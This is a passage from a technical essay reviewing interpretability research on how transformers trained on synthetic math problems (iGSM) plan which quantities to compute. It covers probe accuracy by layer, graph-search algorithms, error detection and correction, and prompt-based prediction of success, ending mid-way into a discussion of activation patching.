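Ye and colleagues care about this question because they see the skill as a possible sign of how general intelligence could arise from training on a narrow task. They argue that working out the relations between things mentioned in a text is a general ability. They suggest that, with some additional training on instructions, a model could use it to discover causal relationships or determine how changing one quantity would affect others. They report no experiments testing this transfer.

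The dep probe comes closest to one. Asking whether a change in Dance Daypack could affect Riverview Film is nearly the same as asking whether Riverview Film depends on it. In that sense, training the probe adapted the model to a new task. But the training took millions of labeled examples, so the probe's final accuracy does not show that the model learned the task quickly or could apply the skill to other kinds of text.

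A better test would measure how many examples the iGSM model needs to learn a related task, such as listing everything that would change if Dance Daypack changed. It would compare that number with the numbers for an untrained model of the same size and for the model that Puduppully and colleagues trained to compute every quantity. If the iGSM model needed fewer examples than the untrained model, that would show that something learned from iGSM transfers. If the model trained to compute everything needed equally few, the useful skill would be reading definitions and following dependencies, and it would not depend on learning to write minimal solutions. Testing the models on texts with different wording and unfamiliar categories would show how far the skill extends beyond iGSM.

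## How layers could work out dependencies

If the model represents which quantities are necessary before it writes its first step, its layers must have already followed chains of dependencies. At least two algorithms could do this, and with either one, a probe at the last layer would predict nece accurately. The algorithms differ in how fast they reach distant quantities and whether they cover quantities the question does not involve.

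### Two candidate algorithms

*Backward search* starts at the query. It keeps a set *N* of necessary quantities, which at first contains only the query, and in each round it adds the direct inputs of everything in the set:

*N₀* = {query}

*Nᵣ₊₁* = *Nᵣ* ∪ inputs(*Nᵣ*)

After *r* rounds, the set contains every quantity within distance *r* of the query, where distance is the number of links on the shortest route.

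*Merging* needs no query. Each quantity *A* has its own set *D*(*A*), which at first contains only its direct inputs. In each round, *A* also takes over the sets of all the quantities in its own set:

*Dᵣ₊₁*(*A*) = *Dᵣ*(*A*) ∪ the sets *Dᵣ*(*B*) of all *B* in *Dᵣ*(*A*)

If every set reaches four links, adding the sets of the quantities at the far edge of *A*'s set extends it by another four, so the reach doubles each round. Once the question is known, the necessary quantities are the queried quantity and the members of its set.

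Consider a chain of nine quantities, numbered 0 to 8, in which 0 is the query and each quantity depends directly only on the next. The chain contains 36 dependencies, direct and indirect.

| Rounds completed | Found by backward search | In the query's set under merging | Dependencies found by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 0–1 | 1–2 | 15 |
| 2 | 0–2 | 1–4 | 26 |
| 3 | 0–3 | 1–8 | 36 |
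| 8 | 0–8 | 1–8 | 36 |

Backward search takes eight rounds and merging takes three, or four if collecting the direct inputs counts as a round. Merging requires more computation per round because it updates every set, but a transformer processes all positions in parallel anyway.

The running example is too shallow to distinguish backward search from merging. Backward search from Central Backpack finds Central Film and Film Backpack in the first round and the other three necessary quantities in the second. Merging completes the query's set in one round. The longest chain in the solution has four links, from Dance Daypack through Central Film, Film Daypack and Film Backpack to Central Backpack, but every necessary quantity is at most two links from the query by its shortest route. A long solution therefore does not always require many rounds.

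On longer chains, probes at intermediate layers could distinguish the algorithms. If each layer performs one round, backward search makes one more distance readable per layer. Under merging, distances 3 and 4 become readable together, and so do distances 5 to 8. Backward search from Central Backpack also never reaches Riverview Film, which the answer does not need, so it would not find that Riverview Film depends on Central Film. Merging would find this dependency, possibly before the question appears.

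Merging is difficult in these models because attention reaches only earlier positions. In the running example, the second sentence defines Film Daypack, and the third defines one of its inputs, Central Film. The hidden states in the second sentence can't contain anything about Central Film's inputs, so the model would have to complete Film Daypack's set later in the text. In the problem-first format, backward search avoids this difficulty because it starts after all the definitions have appeared.

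Mathematical results show that a transformer of moderate depth could do either. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) proves that for *k* ≥ 3, some transformer with *k* layers can look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) links ahead when it chooses its next step in a graph. Six layers give nine links, enough for the chain above, and twelve give 513. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), attention can triple its range at each layer. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that about log₂ *n* repetitions of a block of layers are enough to decide whether a path connects two of *n* points. Nine points would take about four repetitions, but the proof also gives the model *n*³ blank tokens as working space, which is 729 tokens for nine points.

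All three results concern what suitable weights could compute, but training may not find them. Ma and Sojoudi do prove that training can produce a step-by-step graph search, though only for a two-layer model with specially chosen data.

### Readings by layer and distance

Ye and colleagues looked for traces of this computation by probing nece at every layer, not just the last. They tested at least 73,728 problem-quantity pairs in each case, then grouped the results for necessary quantities by distance from the query, from 1 to 8. In a 20-layer model, probes at early layers are accurate mainly for quantities close to the query. Probes at later layers are more accurate overall and are also accurate for distant quantities. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the model works layer by layer, recursively identifying everything the query depends on.

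They note that following *t* links may take fewer than *t* layers, because a single layer could plausibly perform several steps, perhaps with lower accuracy as *t* grows. They add that depth matters less if the training solutions write out the backward search ("I want X, X depends on Y, Y depends on Z, so Z comes first"), since the model then doesn't have to do it internally.

These results show that the early layers lack some information about distant quantities that later layers provide. They include only necessary quantities, so they don't measure how often probing a layer misclassifies an unneeded quantity as necessary.

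Quantities near the query become readable before distant ones, which fits both algorithms. The number of layers between them would be more informative, but Ye and colleagues don't state an exact relation between layers and distance because it depends heavily on the data. The network might instead start at the name that the probe appends and search forward until it reaches the query. This third possibility also fits, because the search would succeed first for quantities close to the query.

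The dep probe is accurate even for quantities the answer doesn't need. Backward search from the query would not produce these readings, so it can't be the model's only algorithm. Merging sets would produce them, but so would a backward search from the first of the two names that the dep probe appends, so the readings don't establish that the model merges sets.

The accuracy of models with different depths provides some indirect evidence. Ye and colleagues trained a wide 4-layer model, which used vectors of 1,920 numbers, and narrower models with more layers and about half as many weights.

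| Hard problems solved (%) | Problem-first, op 21 | Problem-first, op 32 | Question-first, op 21 | Question-first, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, 1,920 numbers per vector | 71.7 | 27.3 | 92.1 | 53.2 |
| 8 layers, 960 numbers per vector | 99.1 | 82.2 | 99.0 | 77.3 |
| 20 layers, 576 numbers per vector | 99.8 | 87.4 | 99.6 | 86.5 |

The 4-layer model does much worse when the question comes last. The question's position should matter little to a model that finishes merging during the description, but a backward search from a question at the end has only a few tokens left to run. The gap therefore suggests that the 4-layer model does much of its search after reading the question. With eight layers, the gap at op 21 disappears, which either algorithm could explain. However, these figures measure complete solutions, and a shallow model may fail for reasons unrelated to tracing dependencies.

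### Algorithms found in models trained on search tasks

Researchers have identified versions of both algorithms in small transformers trained on simpler tasks. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a 6-layer model on trees with 16 nodes. The model receives the list of links in shuffled order, a goal at the end of a branch and the root of the tree, and must write the path from the root to the goal. To choose the first step, it must work out which branch contains the goal. The model wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

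The model mainly searches backward from the goal. For each link from a node A to a node B, the first layer copies A's identity to the position of B. It also copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, the last position attends to the link that leads to the current node and copies the node one level up. With six layers, the model can climb five links.

Linear probes support the first part of this account. Before the first layer, a probe at the position of B could barely identify the link, with an F1 score of 0.11 (an accuracy measure where 1 is perfect). After the first layer, it scored 1.00.

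Brinkmann and colleagues tested the climb with a stricter method called *causal scrubbing*. If the fourth layer's attention only writes the node three links above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that place. When they swapped such outputs, the model kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five links. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that the model's output depends on the node that the account predicts.

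On longer paths, the model searches backward from several nodes and merges the results. The last position traces a path up the tree from the goal. Meanwhile, positions that hold no useful information of their own, such as commas, serve as working memory and trace paths up from other nodes. The last position later joins these partial paths where they overlap. A linear probe could read the expected partial paths after the fourth layer, with an F1 score of 0.93. Replacing the contents of these working-memory positions with those from another tree had no effect on paths of up to four links and little effect at five, but a large effect beyond that. When both searching and merging fail, the model uses a heuristic that favors nodes with further branches below them.

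An iGSM model could use the same combination, joining some chains while it reads the description and then searching backward from the query across whole chains at a time. But its task is harder in one respect, because a quantity in iGSM can have several inputs and a backward search has to track a growing set of them. In a tree, every node has at most one node directly above it, so the climb tracks only one node at a time. Brinkmann and colleagues also limited their detailed analysis to lists that start with the links farthest from the root, although the training lists were shuffled, and iGSM descriptions don't have that helpful order.

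*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) used graphs closer to those in iGSM. Like dependency graphs, these have no cycles, and several links can lead to the same point. The model receives the links, a start and a goal, and has to name the next point on a path from the start to the goal. The researchers built the training problems so that simple heuristics would not help and long and short searches were equally common. After 883 million examples with graphs of up to 41 points, a 6-layer model was nearly perfect, even when it had to look 20 links ahead. Six layers could not search that far by advancing one link per layer, even from both ends at once.

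The researchers' hypothesis was merging: each position stores the set of points reachable from its own point, or the set from which its point is reachable, and attention joins these sets. To test it, they reconstructed the computation separately for each of 2,000 problems:

- They changed the attention weights one at a time and kept those whose change lowered the score of the model's answer or disturbed another important attention step.
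- For each of these, they altered the input to find out which points of the graph the attention step depended on.
- They then checked whether an unbroken series of merges carried information from every point on the correct path to the last position of the last layer.

Saparov and colleagues found such a series in almost all problems that the trained models solved, but not in a model with random weights. Their method discards attention steps that don't fit the hypothesis, so it can't show that merging is all the model does, and they accept that other algorithms or heuristics may operate alongside it. Many merges did not join the largest sets available, so the reach grew more slowly than it could have. A model trained on searches of up to 12 links could handle 13 and 14 links, but not longer searches.

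This model has no causal mask, so every position can attend to the whole list of links, and each point can collect its full set at its own position. The iGSM models can't do this when an input's definition comes later, so merging in iGSM would have to work differently. With eight layers, the share of this model's training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the graphs grew, and making the model bigger did not help. A medium iGSM problem has about 16 to 20 quantities, which is fewer than the number of points in the graphs from the successful runs.

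Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, looked for dependencies in attention patterns, without adding any text to the problem. They measured how strongly the last token attends to each statement of a problem in each layer. They then tested whether a classifier could use these attention patterns to predict which statements the answer requires and at what level of the reasoning each one belongs. The classifier only compares a new pattern with the most similar known ones, so it can learn little by itself. They scaled the scores so that 0 matches a model with random weights and 100 is perfect.

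One of their tasks was to find the *k*-th smallest of 16 numbers. In GPT-2 models trained on it, the attention patterns revealed the *k* smallest numbers with scores of 77 to 94 and, for *k* of at least 2, which of these was the answer with scores of 88 to 98. The *k* smallest numbers were already readable in the lower layers, while the answer became readable only around layer 10 of 12. LLaMA, a pretrained model with 7 billion weights, showed a similar progression on logic puzzles in simple English and on school science questions. Its second layer already attended to the useful statements about as distinctly as later layers did, and the order of the reasoning became readable in the middle layers.

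Hou and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 uses these patterns by removing some of its attention heads (the parallel units within an attention step). Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the 10% of heads that focused most on numbers of a particular size. Removing 40% of the heads that focused on particular positions changed little. For LLaMA they have only a correlation: it answered more accurately on sets of puzzles for which the attention patterns showed the reasoning steps more clearly.

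These experiments hardly test long chains. The logic puzzles require at most one reasoning step, and finding the *k*-th smallest number requires comparing numbers, not following dependencies. Even so, when LLaMA was given four examples, the score for picking out useful statements in the puzzles fell from 45 with four statements to 9 with 24. The last token's attention is therefore a poor guide to which statements matter when a problem contains many irrelevant ones, and iGSM problems can contain several.

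### Which algorithms training discovers

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested how many steps of hidden search a model can discover when training doesn't teach it the intermediate steps. Their graphs are stars, with several equally long branches leading out from a center. The model receives the links and the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. All branches look alike near the center, so the model can beat chance only by tracing the right one. They trained each model on a single branch length, so it could not learn short searches first and then extend them.

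An 8-layer transformer trained from scratch learned to search three steps but failed at four, and more layers or attention heads did not help. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both much larger pretrained models, reached five steps after further training on the task. They could then extend the search to as many as eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps never worked. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven steps from a few examples in the prompt, with its written reasoning turned off.

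In the small transformer, the attention patterns suggest backward search. When the model succeeded on stars with at least three branches, its attention concentrated on the correct branch and moved from the end towards the center over successive layers. When it failed, it spread its attention about evenly over the branches. Xu and colleagues did not confirm this with interventions, so the patterns are weaker evidence than Brinkmann and colleagues' causal scrubbing. Xu and colleagues also trained models to write out the backward search, and these models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. This result agrees with Ye and colleagues' second caveat.

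The three-step limit probably does not apply to models trained on iGSM, where probes read necessary quantities up to eight links from the query. Saparov and colleagues also report searches of 20 links. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference from Saparov's results to the training data, since a mixture of short and long searches lets a model learn a short search and then repeat the same operation. iGSM provides such a mixture. Its solutions also name every necessary quantity, so training gives the model much more guidance than a single correct answer would.

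Research on artificial grammars shows why counting layers is a poor way to count rounds. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, generated sentences by expanding symbols through three levels of rules. The models had to predict the last token of each sentence from all the tokens before it. Linear probes read the hidden symbols and the prediction from existing token positions, without appended text.

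When every symbol expanded into exactly three others, a 3-layer model worked through the grammar one level per layer, starting from the lowest. After each layer, a probe could predict the last token as well as the levels covered so far allow. When symbols could expand into either two or three others, the model also had to work out the structure of each sentence. Parley could not get a 3-layer model to learn this fully. In models with 6 and 12 layers, the most deeply hidden symbol became readable around the middle of the network, and the second half refined the prediction.

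The 12-layer model thus took about twice as many layers as the 6-layer model to reach the same point. A 20-layer iGSM model might likewise spread a few rounds of merging over many layers, and its probe readings could then improve as gradually as they would under backward search. The comparison is limited because a grammar's rules stay the same across sentences, so the model can store them in its weights, while each iGSM problem defines new dependencies.

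A star-shaped iGSM problem would test the hidden search more directly, without a probe. The problem would define two equally long chains of quantities, each starting from a plain number, and ask for the last quantity in one of them. A minimal solution must begin with the number at the start of the correct chain, so the first name the model writes would show whether it had traced the whole chain. Researchers could repeat this with longer chains and models of different depths. If the longest chain a model can handle grows by a fixed amount with each added layer, that would favor backward search, whereas growth by a constant factor would favor merging.

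## What the probes say about the model's mistakes

If the probes read information that the model relies on, their wrong readings should coincide with the model's mistakes. Ye and colleagues checked this for two kinds of faulty step. Some correct solutions include a quantity that the answer does not need, such as Riverview Film in the running example. In wrong solutions, the model often attempts a quantity that is not ready. This would happen in the running example if the solution opened with "Define Central High's Film Studio", because neither input has a value yet.

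Probing can reveal unneeded steps much earlier than readiness mistakes. The nece probe is read before the solution starts, while the readiness reading that matters comes right before the faulty step. The claim that probing can discover some mistakes before the model "opens its mouth" therefore applies mainly to unneeded steps.

### Unneeded steps in correct solutions

The models almost never write unneeded quantities on ordinary problems, so Ye and colleagues used re-asked ones instead. For each unneeded quantity in the model's correct solutions to 4,096 problems, they checked how the nece probe classified it before the solution began. The ranges in the table cover all levels of difficulty.

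| Re-asked problems | Wrong readings, all quantities (%) | Wrong readings, unneeded quantities that the model writes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium, problem-first | 4–7 | 51–68 |
| Medium, question-first | about 2 | 76–78 |
| Hard, problem-first | 8–10 | 76–83 |
| Hard, question-first | 3–4 | 75–83 |

On hard problems in the problem-first format at op 32, for example, the model wrote 1,566 unneeded quantities, and the probe had classified 1,196 of them as necessary. Ye and colleagues conclude that unneeded steps result from errors in the model's planning.

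The comparison in the table is slightly unfair because "all quantities" includes necessary ones. A better comparison would be with unneeded quantities that the model leaves out, but those figures are missing. This flaw could hardly explain the gap, though. If only a third of the quantities at op 32 were unneeded and all of the probe's errors fell on them, the probe would be wrong about 24% of the unneeded quantities, which is still far below 76%.

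A more serious problem is that the 1,566 cases are probably not independent, since Puduppully and colleagues' model tended to write several quantities from the original question's chain in one solution. Traces of that question in the description could cause errors in both the probe and the model. The probe's wrong readings would then predict the model's unneeded steps even if no faulty plan caused those steps.

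Of the unneeded quantities that the model went on to write, the probe had wrongly classified 76% as necessary. Predicting mistakes requires the reverse probability, which is the chance that the model will write an unneeded quantity given that the probe has classified it as necessary. The published counts are not enough to calculate this, but an example shows how far it can be from 76%.

This example assumes that each of the 4,096 problems at op 32 has 25 quantities, that 10 of these are unneeded, and that three quarters of the probe's errors fall on unneeded quantities. At the measured error rate of 8%, the probe is wrong about 8,192 of the 102,400 quantities, and 6,144 of these are unneeded. The only numbers in the table that come from the experiment are 1,196 and 370, along with their sum. The others depend on the assumptions and don't account for the problems that the model gets wrong.

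| Unneeded quantities (partly assumed) | Model writes it | Model leaves it out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe reads "necessary" | 1,196 | 4,948 | 6,144 |
| Probe reads "unneeded" | 370 | 34,446 | 34,816 |
| Total | 1,566 | 39,394 | 40,960 |

In this example, the model writes 19% of the unneeded quantities that the probe misclassifies as needed and 1% of those it classifies correctly. The model is therefore much more likely to write an unneeded quantity when the probe misclassifies it, but it still leaves out about four in five of the misclassified ones.

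This helps answer the earlier question of whether the errors on re-asked problems come from the probe or the model. On medium problem-first problems at op 20, the model writes 435 unneeded quantities, and the probe misclassifies 267 of them. But the probe makes about 4,000 errors in total, roughly one per problem, so the great majority of its errors don't match an unneeded step.

The nece probe would also make a poor warning system on its own, because "necessary" is a normal output and only someone who already has the dependency graph can tell when it is wrong.

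### Steps that are not ready

For wrong solutions, Ye and colleagues located the first wrong quantity. They kept the cases where the correct label was "false", meaning that the quantity was not ready (for can_next) or not both ready and necessary (for nece_next). The table shows how often the probes also output "false" in these cases. Over all quantities, both probes are about 98% to 99% accurate.

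| Correct readings on the first wrong quantity, problem-first | Medium, op 20 | Medium, op 23 | Hard, op 28 | Hard, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can_next | 75.8% (172 of 227) | 70.9% (473 of 667) | 57.1% (128 of 224) | 62.5% (419 of 670) |
| nece_next | 52.2% (119 of 228) | 42.5% (284 of 669) | 42.9% (96 of 224) | 47.2% (317 of 671) |

Of the 669 first wrong quantities at op 23 that were not both ready and necessary, 667 were not ready and two were ready but unneeded. So when the model picks a wrong quantity in a failed solution, it is almost always skipping ahead. Roughly 950 of the 4,096 solutions fail at this level, so there must also be other kinds of failure, such as computing the right quantity from the wrong inputs.

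Ye and colleagues have interpreted the can_next results in nearly opposite ways. In their original paper, from July 2024, they stress the cases where the probe is wrong, and attribute the model's errors mainly to internal states that wrongly mark a quantity as ready, or as ready and necessary. In Part 2.2, the August 2024 sequel, they emphasize that the probe is right in about 60% of cases, and conclude that the model often "knows" it has made a mistake as soon as it has written the name of the wrong quantity. They call this pattern "regretful".

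The can_next results do not support the word "mainly" in the original interpretation, since the probe is right about most of these quantities. The nece_next results fit that interpretation better. The nece_next probe is wrong in 48% to 59% of cases in the problem-first format, but in only 41% to 50% in the question-first format.

The two probes also give inconsistent results. At op 23, the can_next probe classifies 194 of the first wrong quantities as ready, while the nece_next probe classifies 385 as both ready and necessary. Any quantity that is ready and necessary must be ready, so the readings conflict for at least 191 quantities. This makes it hard to treat both readings as evidence of a single belief held by the model. The nece_next probe may partly detect which name the model is likely to write. In the training solutions, the quantities that can follow "Define" are exactly those that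 are ready and necessary, so the name the model is likely to write nearly always belongs to such a quantity, except when the model chooses wrongly.

The sequel defends the 60% figure by comparing it with the 50% expected from guessing and with the probe's usual 99%. The 50% is not a useful baseline, because none of these quantities is ready and a probe that always output "not ready" would score 100%. The comparison with 99% is more relevant, and there the probe does much worse where the model goes wrong. This may be partly because the model's mistakes are difficult cases: the model probably tends to attempt quantities with only one input missing, which would be harder for the probe as well. Testing the probe on other quantities with one missing input would show how much this matters.

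Ye and colleagues also explain why a model would write a name and then "regret" it. Before writing the name, the model has to choose among all the quantities in the problem. Afterward, it can use attention to check the inputs of just that one. This is plausible, but it strengthens the objection that the name supplied in V-probing may itself prompt the network to do this check. If so, high can_next accuracy would not show that the model keeps track, between sentences, of which quantities are ready to compute.

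The figures indicate that, in more than half of these mistakes, the trained network can recognize that the quantity isn't ready once it has the quantity's name. The network has the information it needs but chooses the wrong name.

### Using the probe to correct the solution

The sequel tests whether this information can improve the solutions. After each sentence, the can_next probe checks the quantity the model has just computed. If the probe outputs "not ready", the program deletes the sentence and the model writes a new one, choosing its words at random according to their probabilities. Without this randomness, it would write the same sentence again. The program allows at most ten retries per solution.

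Ye and colleagues tried this with the original probe and with the version that needs far fewer examples. That version uses a rank-32 update to the embeddings and rank-2 updates to the attention weights in all twelve layers. For comparison, they used a perfect detector, which takes the correct labels from the generator, and beam search, which keeps several partial solutions and continues the most probable ones without checking for errors.

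On medium problem-first problems at op 23, regeneration raised accuracy from 78% to 80%. That is about two points better than beam search with 32 partial solutions, and the gain on hard problems at op 32 was similar. With 4,096 problems, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.6 points, so the improvement is probably real, but it is small, and the perfect detector did much better.

The gain is small even though the sequel reports that the probes detect errors with more than 99% accuracy. That figure covers all quantities, most of which are easy. The original probe catches 71% of the mistakes the model makes at op 23. Even so, it catches 473 first mistakes in 4,096 problems, and repairing all of them would have raised accuracy by more than 11 points.

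False alarms probably account for some of the shortfall. If each solution has 20 steps and the probe wrongly outputs "not ready" for 1% of correct steps, there would be about 800 false alarms, compared with 473 justified ones. When a false alarm rejects the only possible step, the model may write that step again and again until it runs out of retries. Repeated sampling also favors mistakes that the probe can't detect, since a wrong step is kept only if the probe accepts it.

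Ye and colleagues then compared regeneration with a change in the training data. At the start of each solution sentence, their program inserted, with a fixed probability, the name of a quantity that was not ready, followed by a special token that cancels it. It could do this several times in a row before giving the correct sentence. The models trained on the same number of tokens as before, and therefore on fewer problems. In one variant, called masking, training left out the predictions of the wrong names so that the model would not learn to write them.

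| Accuracy on the longest problems (%) | Medium, problem-first, op 23 | Medium, question-first, op 23 | Hard, problem-first, op 32 | Hard, question-first, op 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inserted errors | 77.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| Error probability 0.1 | 90.6 | 81.7 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| Error probability 0.2 | 91.6 | 88.3 | 91.7 | 92.1 |
| Error probability 0.5 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Error probability 0.5, masked | 94.8 | 93.2 | 96.2 | 95.8 |

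Each figure is the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating text. Small differences within a column may be due to chance, but the gain at an error probability of 0.5 appears in all four columns and is far larger than the two-point gain from regeneration.

The models did not learn to make many errors. With an error probability of 0.2, they canceled an average of fewer than 0.3 steps per problem, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation. At 0.5, the average rose to between two and four, and masking reduced it. Their correct solutions to ordinary problems still contained almost no unneeded steps.

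Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting one. Light finetuning is enough for detection, but it did not teach correction to a model trained only on error-free solutions. When the training data had an error probability of 0.2, the lightly finetuned models reached at most about 79% accuracy at op 23, compared with 92% for a model trained on such data from the start. They suspect that a model has to revise its internal computations after a mistake, though they did not examine those computations.

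A simpler possibility is that the new data teach the model to choose better names in the first place, because each canceled name is an explicit example of a quantity that is not ready, which error-free solutions never provide. Another experiment fits this explanation. When the canceled name was that of a later step in the same solution, which might or might not be ready, accuracy at op 23 still reached 90% to 91%. Such data mainly teach the model to avoid its most common mistake, skipping ahead.

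### Early comparisons with GPT-4

In 2024, Ye and colleagues looked for the same faults in GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading models. They simplified the problems by using arithmetic modulo 5 and a small fixed set of names, and put five worked examples in the prompt. On 30 problems at each level, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was close to chance from op 9 onward, and GPT-4o's from op 11. The failures they examined included unneeded steps and steps attempted before they were ready.

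They took this as a hint that their findings extend beyond iGSM. The evidence was weak even then, because they could not probe these models and different causes can produce the same faults. Both models are now long out of date, so the results don't show what current models can do.

### Predicting success from the prompt

Since 2025, researchers have used probes on open-weight pretrained models to predict features of a response before the model writes any of it. These probes read positions at the end of the prompt without appending names, so they avoid the timing problem of V-probing. But they usually predict a property of the whole response, such as whether it will be correct, rather than a particular step.

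Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks with one hidden layer on the hidden states of prompts to predict the length of the response, the number of reasoning steps in a math solution, the animal that would appear in a story, the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, and, for each of two kinds of answer, whether it would be right. On models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the probes did better than chance on all six targets, and still did so on datasets they had not trained on. They also predicted response lengths much better than the models did when asked.

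Dong and colleagues count any non-trivial prediction of this kind as response planning, which is a very weak criterion. Hard math problems need more steps than easy ones, and a reader can guess this from the problem alone. Dong and colleagues compare their probes with random guessing and with the models' own estimates, but not with a predictor given only the prompt text. Their results therefore don't show whether the probes detect a plan for the response or only information about the question. They also leave open whether the hidden states influence what the model writes.

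Later studies focus on correctness and use stronger baselines. They usually report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions. The probes also predicted success on other kinds of factual questions, and did so better than the models' stated confidence. However, the probes' AUROC on GSM8K was only about 0.6 to 0.7, according to Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*.

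Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes directly on math and programming tasks and compared the probes with two classifiers, one that uses only the words in the prompt and one that uses only the prompt's length. The table shows some of their results.

| AUROC for predicting success | Success rate (%) | Linear probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, math | 72 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
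| Qwen2.5-1.5B, math | 53 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, math, little reasoning | 87 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, math, much reasoning | 92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, programming | 30 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The probe usually predicts success better than simple properties of the text, but in two of these five cases one such property does at least as well. A linear probe on the prompt predicts less well as GPT-OSS-20B does more of its reasoning in writing. A nonlinear probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information may remain in a form that is harder for a linear probe to read. Another likely reason for the decline is that a longer solution leaves more of the outcome to be decided after the prompt.

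Lugoloobi and colleagues also had difficulty ratings for a set of competition problems, based on human students' results. Linear probes recovered these ratings more accurately than they recovered the model's own success rate, but the probes trained on the model's success predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. So the hidden states contain information about what is hard for this particular model.

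Di Cicco (2026) also focused mainly on length in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. On 444 programming tasks, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether code from a model with 4 billion weights would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 for length alone. After Di Cicco removed everything in the hidden states that was linearly related to length, the probe still reached 0.84. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the study has no baseline for difficulty, so much of the probe's success may come from detecting which tasks are hard.

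Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how far difficulty alone can go. Using 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, Bulut predicted whether each attempt would succeed from the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without any access to the attempt itself. The general relation is

AUROC(all) = *λ* · AUROC(same problem) + (1 − *λ*) · AUROC(different problems)

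where *λ* is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same problem. With only one attempt per problem, *λ* is 0, and the score shows only how well the probe ranks problems. A probe on the prompt gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so its AUROC within a problem is exactly 0.5. It can tell which problems a model is likely to solve, but not which attempt will succeed.

The same issue affects probes that read the first few words of a solution. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. Bulut closely reconstructed the experiment on public data and found a similar overall AUROC of 0.849. When comparing only attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance.

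Other evidence suggests that hidden states sometimes reveal more about a model's mistakes than the text does. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a model that runs its layers repeatedly, using a probe to read its hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning. Among responses that had not yet stated an answer, the probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words of the prompt and those 48 tokens. Some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question. However, only 45 of the 412 answers were wrong, and across questions the hidden states did not outperform every text-only method.

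How well a text baseline predicts correctness depends heavily on the task. In *HARISSA* (2026), a study of when small models can rely on their own answers, a classifier given only the question reached 0.74 on a collection of varied reasoning tasks but 0.53 on medical exam questions. The wording of a reasoning task shows how hard it is, while success on the medical questions depends on whether the model has learned a particular fact. The hidden state after the answer predicted correctness better than the one before it.

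In results that matter for iGSM, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states added about three percentage points or less to the best text baseline for predicting whether an answer would be correct. They added 7.4 points over a word-based classifier for predicting whether the model would decline to answer or make something up. The study explains that declining is the model's own decision, so its hidden states must encode it at some point, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model, which it need not represent.

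The model also chooses which quantity to compute. Ye and colleagues report their results separately for each op and compare quantities within problems, so overall difficulty is less likely to explain these results than it is to explain the predictions of success. However, the text before the solution is the same for every attempt, so the nece readings can't explain why one attempt includes an unneeded step and another does not. The published comparison has only one solution per problem, in which the model always wrote its most probable token. Sampling many solutions to the same re-asked problem would show whether the quantities that the probe misreads are also the ones that the model most often includes unnecessarily.

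## Does the model use what the probes read?

Wrong probe readings tend to coincide with the model's mistakes, but this does not show that the model uses what the probes read. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden states and check whether the output changes as predicted.

### Removing, swapping and steering

*Removal* deletes part of a hidden state *h*. If the columns of a matrix *H* are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace that a probe reads, the changed state is

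*h′* = *h* − *HHᵀh*

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists other versions, which replace the state with an average over many inputs or with the state from a noisy input. If performance drops, the model probably needed something in the deleted part. But removal can also lower performance just by producing a state unlike any in training.

*Swapping*, usually called activation patching, copies hidden states from one run of the model (the donor) into another (the recipient). This allows a more specific prediction, because the output should change to the one that fits the donor. Researchers can swap whole states or only the part along one direction *v*, a vector of length 1:

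*h′* = *h* + (*vᵀh*_donor − *vᵀh*) *v*

*Steering* adds or amplifies a direction and tests whether the output moves the intended way.

Probes can fail such tests even when they decode very well. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained linear probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, a pretrained language model. They then swapped the values along the probe's direction between two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and measured how far the model's predicted decade was from that of the donor, the person whose value was swapped in. They compared an ordinary probe, a probe with a penalty on large weights, and a direction trained only to make the swaps work.

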